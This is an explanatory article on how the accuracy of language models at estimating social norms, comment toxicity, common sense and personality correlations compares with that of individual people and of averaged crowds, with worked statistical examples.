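One could remove the mismatch by asking the model for its own rating of how appropriate a behaviour is. It would give a number, but it isn't obvious what the number would mean, since a model has no experience of riding buses or putting up with other people's phone calls. Its answer might reflect the opinions most common in its training text, in which case it would be close to an estimate of the average. It might instead reflect the values its developers encouraged in training, or a character the prompt led it to play.

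Researchers can use a model's answers about its own view without settling whether models have opinions. The model's own rating can mean the answer it gives when asked for its own view. If a model gives kissing at the movies a 7 both for itself and for the average American, asking for its own view has added little. If it gives 9 for itself and 5 for the average American, and keeps doing so when the question is reworded, it at least treats the two questions differently. One study of common sense has asked both questions. A full comparison would need both kinds of answer from both people and models.

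Asking one model a question 555 times would not be like asking 555 participants, who have different lives and opinions. How much the model's answers vary depends partly on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. Strimling and colleagues set it to 0.5 for GPT-4.5 and could not set it for GPT-5. A higher temperature would usually make the answers more varied, but they would still come from a single model.

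The score would also mean something different. A model whose own ratings were close to the group average would have conventional opinions, or at least give conventional answers. A model that gave unusual answers might know the norms just as well, in the same way that the bus passenger can answer 8 and know that most people disagree with her.

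## Results when people and models answer the same question

The other way to remove the mismatch is a *same-task comparison*, in which researchers give people the same question as the models and score both against the same target. Three research teams have run one. In two of the tests, leading models did better than a typical person, and in the third, most models did worse.

### The 555 scenarios again, with estimates from people

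The four researchers who had compared GPT-4.5 with 555 Americans later ran the test they had called for. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 320 people on the same 555 scenarios, asking both to estimate Americans' average ratings. The correct answers were still the group averages from the earlier survey, but participants no longer had to hold conventional views themselves to do well.

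The models still clearly outperformed the average person. In their later study of 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues describe the models as more accurate than "most human participants". Both descriptions are more modest than the 2025 result, in which the models outperformed 96% to 100% of people. But "most" could mean 60% or 99%, so it is unclear whether that share fell when people answered the same question as the models, or by how much.

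Participants had trouble in large part because they often treated a behaviour as simply right or wrong and gave an extreme answer, even though the question was about an average. Group averages rarely fall at the end of a scale, because nearly everyone would have to give the same extreme answer. For example, an average of 9 out of 9 is possible only if everyone answers 9.

The ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst in 2025 give an idea of how much error this habit can cause. A participant who always knew whether the average was above or below the middle of the scale, but only ever answered 9 or 0, would have picked the right side on all ten and still missed by 3.4 points on average. GPT-4.5 picked the wrong side on three of them (though one of those averages was only just below the middle) and missed by 3.1 points on average. Someone who knew nothing about norms and answered 4.5 every time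 would have missed by only 1.1.

Most of these ten averages lie near the middle of the scale, where extreme answers produce the largest errors, so the participant would do better on a typical scenario. But the example shows that a person can know a norm quite well and still score worse than a model because of how she uses the scale.

Some participants may also have given their own opinion instead of an estimate. Many of König-Kersting's participants seem to have read their instructions carelessly, and if some of the 320 did the same, they were not actually doing the same task as the models. Still, people can distinguish between the two questions, as the Princeton students did.

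Averaging several answers helped people much more than it helped models. The models' errors were similar from one run to the next and even from one model to another, so combining their estimates improved accuracy only slightly. The 2025 data had already suggested this. Strimling and colleagues found that the errors of any two of the four models in that study had a correlation of between 0.29 and 0.60. All four models underestimated how acceptable Americans find mumbling at the movies, by 2.1 to 3.0 points, and the mean of their estimates was still 2.6 points too low.

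People made larger errors than models, but their errors were more idiosyncratic, so averaging made their estimates much more accurate. If one person answers 0 for mumbling at the movies and another answers 9, their mean is 4.5, only half a point from the group average of 4.0. Extreme answers therefore hurt a group's accuracy far less than an individual's. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues found that mixtures of people and models did substantially better than either alone, because the two tend to make different errors. For example, a model's answer that is one point too low can offset a few people's average that is one point too high.

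### Estimating how many people find a comment toxic

In the experiment by Amin and colleagues, the answers were percentages. The researchers used 120 online comments, balanced by target group and level of toxicity. One set of people gave their own ratings on a five-level scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The share who chose either of the two toxic levels served as the group average. Other people, who saw none of these ratings, estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic or very toxic. The models received the same question and definitions of toxicity.

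This design is cleaner than that of the 2025 norms study because the people and models all had the same estimation task, and none belonged to the target panel. The answer formats differed slightly, since people chose one of eleven bands, such as 41–50%, and models gave a whole percentage. Each band is only about ten points wide, so replacing an exact answer with the middle of its band would move it by at most about five points.

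Each non-binary participant judged 24 comments. Amin and colleagues recruited 97 of them and took the answers about women and men from an earlier experiment that three of the researchers had worked on. The correct answers are much less certain for non-binary people:

| Per comment | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People giving their own rating | 54.8 | 54.2 | 15.2 |
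| People estimating the percentage | 8.4 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Standard error of the correct answer if the group splits evenly | 7 points | 7 points | 13 points |

The last row is calculated from the first, using √(0.25/n) as the standard error of a 50% share. For non-binary people, even a perfect estimator would often have missed the "correct" answer on a divisive comment by ten percentage points or more.

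The main comparison was between the mean squared error of one estimate from a person and that of one estimate from a model. All three GPT models in that comparison had a smaller error than a single person, for all three groups. Both parts of the error were smaller, as the models were less biased and their answers varied much less than people's.

People and models also tended to be biased in different directions. People underestimated how many members of a group would call a comment toxic, while some models overestimated the number. Amin and colleagues suggest that developers may have made these models cautious about harmful language.

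Another of their experiments fits this suggestion. They compared several models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant. When estimating women's judgments, Google's Gemma 3 12B was off in one direction by an average of about 1 percentage point before post-training and about 10 points after it. For Mistral AI's Ministral 3 14B, this bias grew from about 2 points to 9. But post-training also cut the variance of the models' answers to around a tenth of its earlier level, so a single answer became much more predictable. A more biased estimator can be worthwhile if its answers vary less, at least when only one answer is available.

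People did worse when they estimated the judgments of the other gender. The increase in error was larger for women estimating men's judgments than for men estimating women's. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, one model that Amin and colleagues tested for comparison, had a similar error when estimating men's and women's judgments.

Amin and colleagues explain this by two mistakes that push in the same direction. Someone who estimates the other gender's opinions may remember the wrong people, and may also fall back on their own idea of what counts as toxic. If each mistake makes the estimate 10 points too low, the total bias is 20 points, and the squared error from bias is 400. If the mistakes occurred separately, each would produce a squared error of 100, for a total of 200. This may well happen, but the experiment did not measure the two mistakes separately. Amin and colleagues also use the example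 of men who underestimate how many women object to something, but the increase was smaller in that direction.

People's estimates of their own group are more relevant for comparison with the norms studies, in which Americans estimated the views of other Americans. The GPT models did better than people estimating their own group, too.

Amin and colleagues tested models from several families, the smallest with a billion *parameters* (the numbers a model learns in training). Some models did better than people and others did worse. Larger models were usually more accurate, but some mid-sized models did better than larger ones from other families. People did better than most models at telling how men's and non-binary people's judgments of a comment differ.

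Models often gave worse estimates when they reasoned before answering. Amin and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning tended to shift from how many people would find a comment toxic to whether the comment fit the definition of toxicity. The models then based their estimates on that judgment. For instance, if a comment clearly fits the definition, a model might answer 95% when only 60% of the group objects to it. A careless participant makes a similar mistake when she gives her own rating instead of an estimate. Whether this shift increased a model's error depended on the direction of its existing bias.

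### Knowing the majority view and sharing it

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, put both kinds of question to both people and models. They used 4,407 short statements from news stories, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, databases of everyday facts and online participants. In September 2022, 2,046 people, nearly all of them in the United States, had answered two questions about 50 statements each:

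- Do you agree with this statement?
- Do you think most other people would agree with this statement?

About 23 people judged each statement. The researchers later asked 35 models the same two questions about all 4,407 statements, in separate chats so that one answer could not influence the other.

The correct answer for a statement is the majority's answer to the first question, which is "yes" if at least half of the people agreed. From this, Nguyen and colleagues calculated three scores:

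- *Consensus* is the percentage of statements on which the respondent's own answer matches the majority's.
- *Awareness* is the percentage of statements on which the respondent is right about what most people think.
- *Commonsensicality* combines the two as √(consensus × awareness).

Multiplying the two scores means that a high one can't fully make up for a low one. A respondent with a consensus of 90 and an awareness of 40 gets 60, less than the ordinary average of 65.

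Of the 21 people who judged the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, disagreed but said that most people would agree. Its own answer therefore counted as wrong on consensus, while its prediction counted as right on awareness. When asked whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would, the models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time, and most of the exceptions were aphorisms.

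| Model | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | July 2023 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 |

The median person's commonsensicality was 79.4, and 25 of the 35 models scored below that. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral AI, scored higher than 64.5% of the people. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third. Nguyen and colleagues made each of these comparisons on the 50 statements that the person had judged, so no one scored below a model because they were given harder statements.

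These percentages look very different from the ones in the norms study, but the differences in score behind them are small. Mixtral-8x22B was 2.9 points above the median person. The formula for the share of people beaten shows how little that is over 50 yes-or-no answers. Suppose that the commonsensicality score is simply the proportion of correct answers, that everyone's long-run score is about 80%, and that people and the model err independently. The difference between them on one statement then has a standard deviation of about 0.57, and the model should beat

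Φ(0.029 × √50 / 0.57) ≈ 64%

of people. This is almost exactly the reported share, although the assumptions are crude and some of the agreement must be luck. For GPT-5, which was 3.7 points below the median, the same calculation gives 32%. So the best model's lead was real but modest, and most of the leading models trailed by only a few points.

### Why the verdicts differ

| | Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues | Amin and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
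| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 320 | About 3 to 8 estimators per comment and group | 2,046 |
| Answer | Estimate of the average | Estimated percentage | Yes or no |
| Target | Group average | Share who find a comment toxic | Majority answer |
| Does sharing the majority view count? | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Models clearly better than the average person | GPT models better than a single person | 25 of 35 models below the median person |

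In the common-sense study, newer and more popular models did not reliably have more common sense by its measure. All but one of the models came out between October 2022 and June 2024. A current model might well do better, but the one later model, GPT-5, scored below the median person, even though it beat 99% of the participants in the 2025 norms study. It also scored about five points lower than a version of GPT-4 that was more than a year older. Nguyen and colleagues found ratings for 24 of the models on LMArena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. These ratings were not significantly related to commonsensicality (the correlation was 0.22).

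Rewarding agreement with the majority put GPT-5 at a particular disadvantage. It ranked 25th out of 35 on consensus, which measures agreement with the majority, but 11th on awareness, which measures knowledge of what most people think. People's two scores were usually close together, which suggests that the median person's awareness score was also about 79. If so, GPT-5 would be roughly level with that person on awareness alone.

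But this does not explain the result for the models as a whole. Ten of them had a commonsensicality score above the human median of 79.4, and only eleven had an awareness score above 79.4. If the median person's awareness is about 79, leaving agreement out of the score would move just one model, GPT-5, from below the median to slightly above it.

The yes-or-no format probably matters more, because it removes the main disadvantage people had in the norms follow-up. Someone who thinks everyone agrees with a statement and someone who thinks 60% do will both answer "yes", and both are right if the true figure is 57%. The participant who only ever answers 0 or 9 would have been right on all ten of GPT-4.5's worst scenarios if only the side of the scale had counted, and GPT-4.5 would have been right on seven.

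The format can also cause a close estimate to be marked wrong. Suppose a model estimates that 48% of people agree with a statement when 57% do. The estimate is only nine points off, but the model answers "no" and gets no credit. A test scored only on which view is more common doesn't measure how well a model estimates the share of people who hold each view.

The answer key is also unreliable when opinion is nearly evenly split. If 57% of the population agrees with a statement, a random panel of 23 people will have a majority against it about a quarter of the time. A respondent who knows the population's majority view is then marked wrong. Many of the statements split people nearly evenly, which limits how well any person or model can score.

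People also had a slight advantage, because their own answers counted towards the majority. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by adding each model's vote to the human votes and recalculating its score. GPT-5's score rose from 75.7 to 77.0, closing about a third of the gap to the median person's score, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Finally, the statements differ from everyday norms. Some are about the physical world ("A ball is round"), and others are political slogans or sayings that can be read in several ways. Almost all the models scored higher on facts and on statements about the physical world than on figures of speech and statements about social life. A low score on this test therefore doesn't mean a model would be bad at estimating how Americans feel about eating on a bus.

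The models' original advantage over a typical person remains in both tests with graded answers, so asking people and models different questions did not create it. The claim that models beat nearly everyone is weaker, because it comes from the test that scored people's own ratings. When participants estimate the average instead, how much their error shrinks depends largely on whether they are willing to use the middle of the scale.

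## Comparing a model with a crowd instead of one person

All of these tests compare a model with one person at a time, which may be the wrong comparison. Developers train language models on text by an enormous number of people, so a model's estimate could behave like an average of many people's views. When a roomful of people guess how many jelly beans are in a jar, the mean of their guesses is usually closer to the true number than most of the individual guesses are. If a model gets the same advantage from its training text, we should expect it to beat one person, and it would be more informative to measure how many people's estimates must be averaged to match its accuracy.

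Trott (2024) introduced a measure for comparing a model with a crowd in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*. A *crowd* is several people whose answers a researcher averages before scoring. The measure, called the *number needed to beat*, is the size of the smallest crowd whose averaged answers are more accurate than the model's.

### How averaging reduces error

The expected squared error of one estimate is b² + v, its squared bias plus its variance. Averaging several people's estimates doesn't change the bias. If people guess 0.3 points too high on average, so does the crowd. It does reduce the variance, because one person's high guess offsets another's low one. But people who grew up with the same customs and watch the same films tend to make similar errors. The *error correlation*, r, measures this similarity and is 0 if their random errors are unrelated and 1 if they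 are identical.

The variance of an average of k answers is the sum of their k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k². Each covariance is rv, so the variance is

[kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = rv + (1 − r)v / k

Adding the squared bias gives the formula that Amin and colleagues use to compare people with models:

expected squared error of k averaged answers = b² + rv + (1 − r)v / k

Only the last term shrinks as the crowd grows, so no crowd can get below the sum of the other two.

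Take an invented example in which people's estimates have a bias of 0.3, a variance of 4 and an error correlation of 0.05:

| People averaged | Squared bias | Shared variance | Remaining variance | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 3.80 | 4.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

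Suppose the model is more biased than people but much more consistent, with a bias of 0.8 and a variance of 0.05. Its expected squared error is 0.64 + 0.05 = 0.69, about a sixth of one person's, so on a long questionnaire the model would beat nearly everyone. But ten people together do slightly better than the model and nine do slightly worse, so the number needed to beat is ten.

The number of people needed to match the model can change abruptly. If the model's bias were 0.5 instead of 0.8, its squared error would be 0.30, just above the crowd's floor of 0.29, and matching it would take about 380 people. With a bias of 0.4, no crowd of any size would match it. A very large number may therefore mean only that the model's error is close to the crowd's floor.

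Averaging the crowd's estimate with the model's gives a smaller squared error than either alone. If their errors, including their biases, are unrelated, the squared error of the average is a quarter of the sum of their squared errors, which here is (0.67 + 0.69) / 4 = 0.34. If the ten people and the model always erred in the same direction, it would be 0.46. The 2026 follow-up on American norms also found a gain from combining people's estimates with models'.

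### Whether the crowd gives opinions or estimates

Members of a crowd can either estimate the group's average or give their own ratings. If they estimate the average, the formula applies unchanged. If they give their own ratings and are a random sample of the group, their errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, because the correct answer is the mean of the group's ratings. The expected squared error is then σ²/k, which approaches zero as the crowd grows.

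Whether it is better to ask people about the group or about themselves depends on how many are asked. A single Princeton student came closer to the average student's comfort with drinking by estimating it than by describing their own. For a crowd of k students, the squared error is about 0.6 + 2.6/k if they estimate the average and 7.3/k if they describe themselves, assuming that they err independently. Estimating therefore gives the smaller error for up to seven students, and describing themselves does for eight or more, because averaging over more students reduces the error from their differences but not the error from their shared mistake about other students.

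We can use σ²/k to estimate how many people's ratings must be averaged to match the accuracy of each model in the original norms study. The variance of people's ratings was about 4, and GPT-4.5's mean squared error was about 0.7. About 0.1 of that error comes from uncertainty in the group averages, which are based on only a few dozen ratings each, and a new crowd's error would include the same 0.1. Subtracting it leaves 0.6, and 4/k falls below 0.6 when k reaches 7. So GPT-4.5, which beat each of the 555 participants, was about as accurate as the average of six or seven of them. Claude Sonnet 4 beat 98% of participants, and by the same calculation it was about as accurate as the average of three or four.

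These figures are rough because they assume normally distributed errors and a typical spread for every scenario, but they separate the two models much better than 100% and 98% do. They also fit what Amin and colleagues found for toxic comments, where one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. When people estimated the percentage instead, the accuracy of their average improved quickly as the crowd grew and then levelled off, as the formula predicts when people share some of their errors.

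### The first measurements

Trott used four sets of ratings from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Researchers in this field often need to know how people perceive particular words, so they publish average ratings. The four sets covered how concrete a word's meaning is, how positive or negative it is (its *valence*), how closely two uses of a word are related (as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb"), and how much a word's form resembles its meaning (its *iconicity*).

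In this study, Trott gave GPT-4 the same task as people, with instructions matched as closely as possible to those of the original raters, so it gave its own rating of each item. He then recruited new participants, who each rated one list of about 50 to 84 items, and averaged the ratings of every possible combination of two people, three people and so on, up to 500 combinations per list. He scored the ratings by their correlation with the published averages.

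| Rating | GPT-4's correlation | Average person's correlation | Number needed to beat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relatedness | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Concreteness | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Iconicity | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| Valence | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

GPT-4 did better than about 70% of individuals on concreteness and about 80% on valence. Although these percentages are similar, it took the average of three people to beat GPT-4 on concreteness and the average of eleven to beat it on valence.

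The figure of eleven is unreliable. After Trott excluded careless participants, the valence lists had about eight people each on average, so only a few lists had enough people for a crowd of eleven. The result also depends on the kind of correlation. The table uses rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the words. With ordinary correlations, no crowd in the data beat GPT-4 on valence, and GPT-4 was no better than one person on relatedness. Trott chose these four sets because earlier work suggested that GPT-4 did better than individual people on them, so they can't show how often a model beats one person in general.

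Still, these crowds are small for a model trained on hundreds of billions of words. The number of people needed to beat the model measures its accuracy, not how many people's writing it was trained on. A model trained on the writing of a million people could be only as accurate as the average of three people, because more text removes random error but doesn't correct the ways in which writing misrepresents what people think.

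Trott also tried two ways of combining GPT-4's ratings with people's. One gave GPT-4 half the weight, and the other counted it as one more participant. For ratings of concreteness, both methods did better than people alone in crowds of fewer than six. In larger crowds, giving GPT-4 half the weight stopped helping, because the people's average was considerably more accurate than the model's ratings and this method gave the model's errors too much weight.

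### Counting data instead of people

The idea behind the number needed to beat is older than language models. In 2007 the economist Ido Erev and colleagues proposed judging a theory of behaviour in games by its "equivalent number of observations", the number of people one would have to observe for their average behaviour to predict as well as the theory. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) mention this as a forerunner of their own measure, the *equivalent sample size*, which is the amount of data an ordinary statistical method needs to predict as accurately as the language model.

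One study tested GPT-4 on a long-running American household survey. The researchers gave the model a description of each respondent, including details such as age, job, state, religion and parents' education, and had it predict one further fact, such as whether the person owned a home. They then trained standard prediction methods on more and more of the survey's records until those methods predicted as well as GPT-4.

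| Fact to predict | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homeownership | Wrong for 24% of people | 590 to 676 |
| Drinking | Wrong for 40% | 41 to 59 |
| Hourly wage | Typically about $12.50 off | 17 to 20 |
| Smoking | Wrong for 23% | 1 |

The ranges come from using two different prediction methods, and each figure is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

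GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on homeownership and smoking, but its knowledge was worth around 600 records for homeownership and possibly nothing for smoking. The error rates alone don't show this difference, presumably because most respondents don't smoke, so even a very crude rule is seldom wrong about smoking.

The figure of 600 refers to records used to train a statistical method, not to a crowd of 600 people. The method predicts a fact about one individual rather than a group average. A method that learns slowly needs more records to match the language model, which makes the model look better. An equivalent sample size therefore can't be compared with a number needed to beat, even though both sound like a number of people.

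### Crowds of experts

A study of personality questionnaires is the clearest example of how much it can matter whether a model is compared with one person or with a crowd. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) used 249 pairs of statements, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". The task was to predict the correlation, from −1 to 1, between people's agreement with one statement and their agreement with the other. The correct answers came from a large existing survey.

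The participants were 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and behavioural science, ranging from graduate students to professors. Most judged 30 pairs each. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and PersonalityMap, a specialised program trained only on personality data. The people and the models had the same task, so the mismatch in the norms study does not arise here.

The researchers first compared individuals, then took the median prediction for each pair within each group. Each median combined predictions from at least 16 laypeople or 18 experts, but from only three runs of each language model.

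| | Average error of one respondent | Share of experts beaten | Correlation of median predictions with the correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople | 0.29 | – | 0.88 |
| Experts | 0.20 | – | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 70% | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 95% | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 100% | 0.91 |

Claude 3 Opus beat 95% of the experts individually, but the experts' median predictions correlated more closely with the correct answers than Claude's did. Even the laypeople's median predictions correlated more closely than those of either language model, although GPT-4o had beaten about 96% of laypeople individually.

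The result is less clear for the size of the errors. The experts' median had a significantly smaller average error than GPT-4o, but its lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. The laypeople's median had about the same average error as GPT-4o and a larger one than Claude 3 Opus. Only PersonalityMap matched the experts' median on every measure.

The formula helps to explain why the two measures disagree. Laypeople tended to overstate positive correlations and understate negative ones, so their guesses were too high. Taking the median doesn't remove an error that most people share, so this one counts in full towards the average error. But it doesn't affect the correlation between guesses and true values, because adding the same amount to every guess leaves that correlation unchanged. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that models are good at estimating how large such correlations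 usually are, while people are better at judging which pairs go together more strongly than others.

Pooled human forecasts are not always more accurate than a model's. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*) is the largest comparison. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. In these experiments, researchers show people different versions of a text and compare their answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how a varied sample of Americans would answer after reading each version, and took the difference between versions as its prediction.

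GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier working paper on the project, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled experts. However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, an error that correlation does not measure.

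*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found much the same for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, and the averaged forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87. A much smaller group of experts might have done nearly as well as the 119, because the error of a crowd that size is probably close to the lowest that averaging can reach. In the invented example, going from 30 people to 119 lowers the squared error only from 0.42 to 0.32.

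These studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so a current model might match a larger crowd. They show that a model that beats most individuals can either match a crowd or do worse than one, so we can't determine how a model compares with a crowd from the share of people it beats.

### Why a crowd of models gains less

The 2026 norms follow-up found that averaging helps models much less than people. Averaging reduces only the random error in the formula, and one model's answers to a repeated question have little of it. In the invented example, bias makes up 0.64 of the model's squared error of 0.69, so no number of runs could bring the error below 0.64.

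Schoenegger and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature to make its answers more varied, then took the median of 30 runs. On most measures this did no better than three runs at the lowest temperature, though the correlation with the correct answers improved. The averaged answers had a reliability of 0.993, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

Averaging different models should work better, provided that they make different mistakes. But the four models in the original norms study often made the same ones, as the correlations between their errors show:

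| Pair of models | Error correlation |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.29 |

The six correlations average 0.49. Perhaps 0.1 of this comes from chance errors in the group averages, which affect every model's score in the same way. If we treat each model's MAE as proportional to its typical error, averaging all four models would give an MAE of about 0.61, given these correlations. GPT-4.5 alone had 0.68, so adding the other three models would reduce the error by only about a tenth. Averaging the answers of four equally accurate people with unrelated errors would halve the error.

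The models probably make similar mistakes because they learned from similar text. If novels and films show more kissing in movie theaters than real audiences accept, as Strimling and colleagues suggest, every model trained on them will tend to overestimate how acceptable it is. Amin and colleagues also found that mixing models from different developers reduced error consistently but modestly, and that the mixture often did worse than its best model.

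A weighted combination of models can be more accurate than their plain average. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, had 15 models estimate the probability of events from an online prediction market, without web search. On 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended, he scored the estimates by their mean squared distance from the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The plain average of the models scored 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 one gets by always answering 50%. A weighted combination, with weights learned from earlier questions, scored 0.241. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the others', and were almost unrelated to each model's own accuracy.

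(Douven's scores say little about how well AI can now forecast. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems built for the purpose now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions.)

### When one person is the right opponent

Someone who wonders whether she can bring her dog to a family dinner might ask a friend or a chatbot, but she won't survey eleven people and average their answers. Schoenegger and colleagues similarly argue that when a professional decision will be made by either one human judge or one model, the relevant comparison is with individuals. No human adviser meets the standard set by a crowd, so it seems unfair to hold only the model to it.

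This objection is right when it comes to advice. But the friend should then do the same task as the chatbot and judge how the others at the dinner would react, rather than say how she feels about dogs herself. She may also know the family, and a test about average Americans doesn't measure that knowledge.

A researcher who wants to replace a survey with a model is comparing the model with a crowd, so the number needed to beat shows how many people she could avoid recruiting. Trott estimated that beating GPT-4 with human raters would cost almost ten times as much as using the model for concreteness, and over thirty times as much for valence. But a researcher who needs precise averages would recruit far more than the minimum. With 40 ratings per scenario, as in the norms study, the squared error of the average is about 4/40 = 0.1, a sixth of GPT-4.5's. A model about as accurate as the average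 of six or seven people is useful for a pilot study but a poor substitute for the full survey.

The crowd is also the better comparison for claims about what people know collectively. If a model outscores almost every American on a test of American norms, that supports the claim that it knows those norms better than almost any individual American, but it isn't enough to show that the model knows them better than Americans do collectively.

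Even for everyday advice, comparing a model with one person misses the effect of many people using the same model. Amin and colleagues warn that a model whose answers are stable but biased can narrow the range of views that people encounter. If a million Americans had each asked a friend about kissing at the movies, some friends would have been too permissive and others too strict. With GPT-4.5, nearly all of them would have gotten an answer that greatly understated how much other people mind it.

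## What accuracy about an average shows about social understanding

It is tempting to move from a model's score to a large claim about the model. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The average rating of a behaviour is the social norm.
2. The closer someone's answers are to the averages, the better they know the norms.
3. Knowing the norms is social understanding.
4. So a model that comes closer than most people understands social life better than most people.

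Strimling and colleagues don't quite draw this conclusion. They write that their result does not necessarily imply a human-like social intelligence, and that they tested whether a model can extract "a collective social signal" from its training data. But they also credit the models with "robust social understanding" and propose treating a model as just another participant in a study of social cognition, so a reader could easily think they accept the full argument.

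### When nobody holds the average view

We usually call something a norm because people share it. Suppose half of a town's residents rate praying aloud on a bus 9 and the other half rate it 1. The average is 5, but nobody thinks the behaviour is middling, and the town has two opposed norms, or perhaps none. In a second town everyone answers 5, so the average is the same but the residents share a mild indifference. Someone who prays aloud on the bus will offend half the passengers in the first town and hardly anyone in the second, but a visitor who knew only the averages couldn't predict that difference.

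The best reply is that clear norms don't have this problem, since an average near either end of the scale does identify a shared view. That seems right, but it doesn't cover scenarios such as kissing at the movies, which has an average of 4.57. For those, we also need the spread of ratings, though a defender can add that researchers could ask a model for that too.

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of getting a model to reproduce the full range of people's answers. In the study, 727 Americans rated short moral scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and the methods were compared on 144 of those scenarios. The usual method is to ask the model the same question hundreds of times and treat its answers as coming from different people. The alternatives were to ask the model what share of people would choose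 each rating, or for the mean and standard deviation. The table gives the share of answers that would have to move to a different rating to turn the predicted distribution into the real one.

| Method | GPT-5 | Average of four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the same question 500 times | 54% | 61% |
| Ask for the share choosing each rating | 27% | 42% |
| Ask for the mean and standard deviation | 30% | 33% |

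Asking the same question repeatedly did badly partly because a model gives much the same answer every time. That prompt also asked for the model's own rating, while the others asked about people, so the methods differed in more than one way. But in a second dataset, a survey of family values in 32 countries, the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, and it still did far worse than asking for the shares directly. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 52% of the answers would have had to move with the repeated prompt, against 13% with the direct question.

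Models can partly predict how much people disagree, but they predict averages better. GPT-5's ratings of the moral scenarios correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97, while its estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real ones at only 0.53. The regression slope reported by Dillion and colleagues implies that these estimates also varied nearly twice as much between scenarios as the real standard deviations did. In the norms study, models estimated only the average, so we can't tell whether a model that answered 4.5 was predicting general indifference or strong disagreement.

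### Two ways of being close

"Closer to the averages" can mean a lower mean absolute error (MAE) or a higher R², the square of the correlation. R² measures how much of the variation in the averages could be reproduced by rescaling the estimates along a straight line. In the norms study, GPT-5 had the better R² (0.91 against GPT-4.5's 0.89), but GPT-4.5 had the better MAE (0.68 against GPT-5's 0.81).

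An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Scenario | Group average | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singing on a bus | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Eating on a bus | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Reading on a bus | 7 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| *R²* | | *1.00* | *0.92* |
| *MAE* | | *1.0* | *0.5* |

Model A gets the order and relative distances exactly right but exaggerates every difference. Model B gets the relative distances slightly wrong but is closer to each average.

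Someone who knew the real averages for a few dozen scenarios could use them to correct Model A's exaggeration, and could do the same for GPT-5. After the best straight-line correction, a model's typical error is proportional to √(1 − R²), which is 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.33 for GPT-4.5. GPT-5's error would then be about 10% smaller than GPT-4.5's, instead of 19% larger. (This is rough, because it compares squared errors with absolute ones and the published R² values have only two decimals.)

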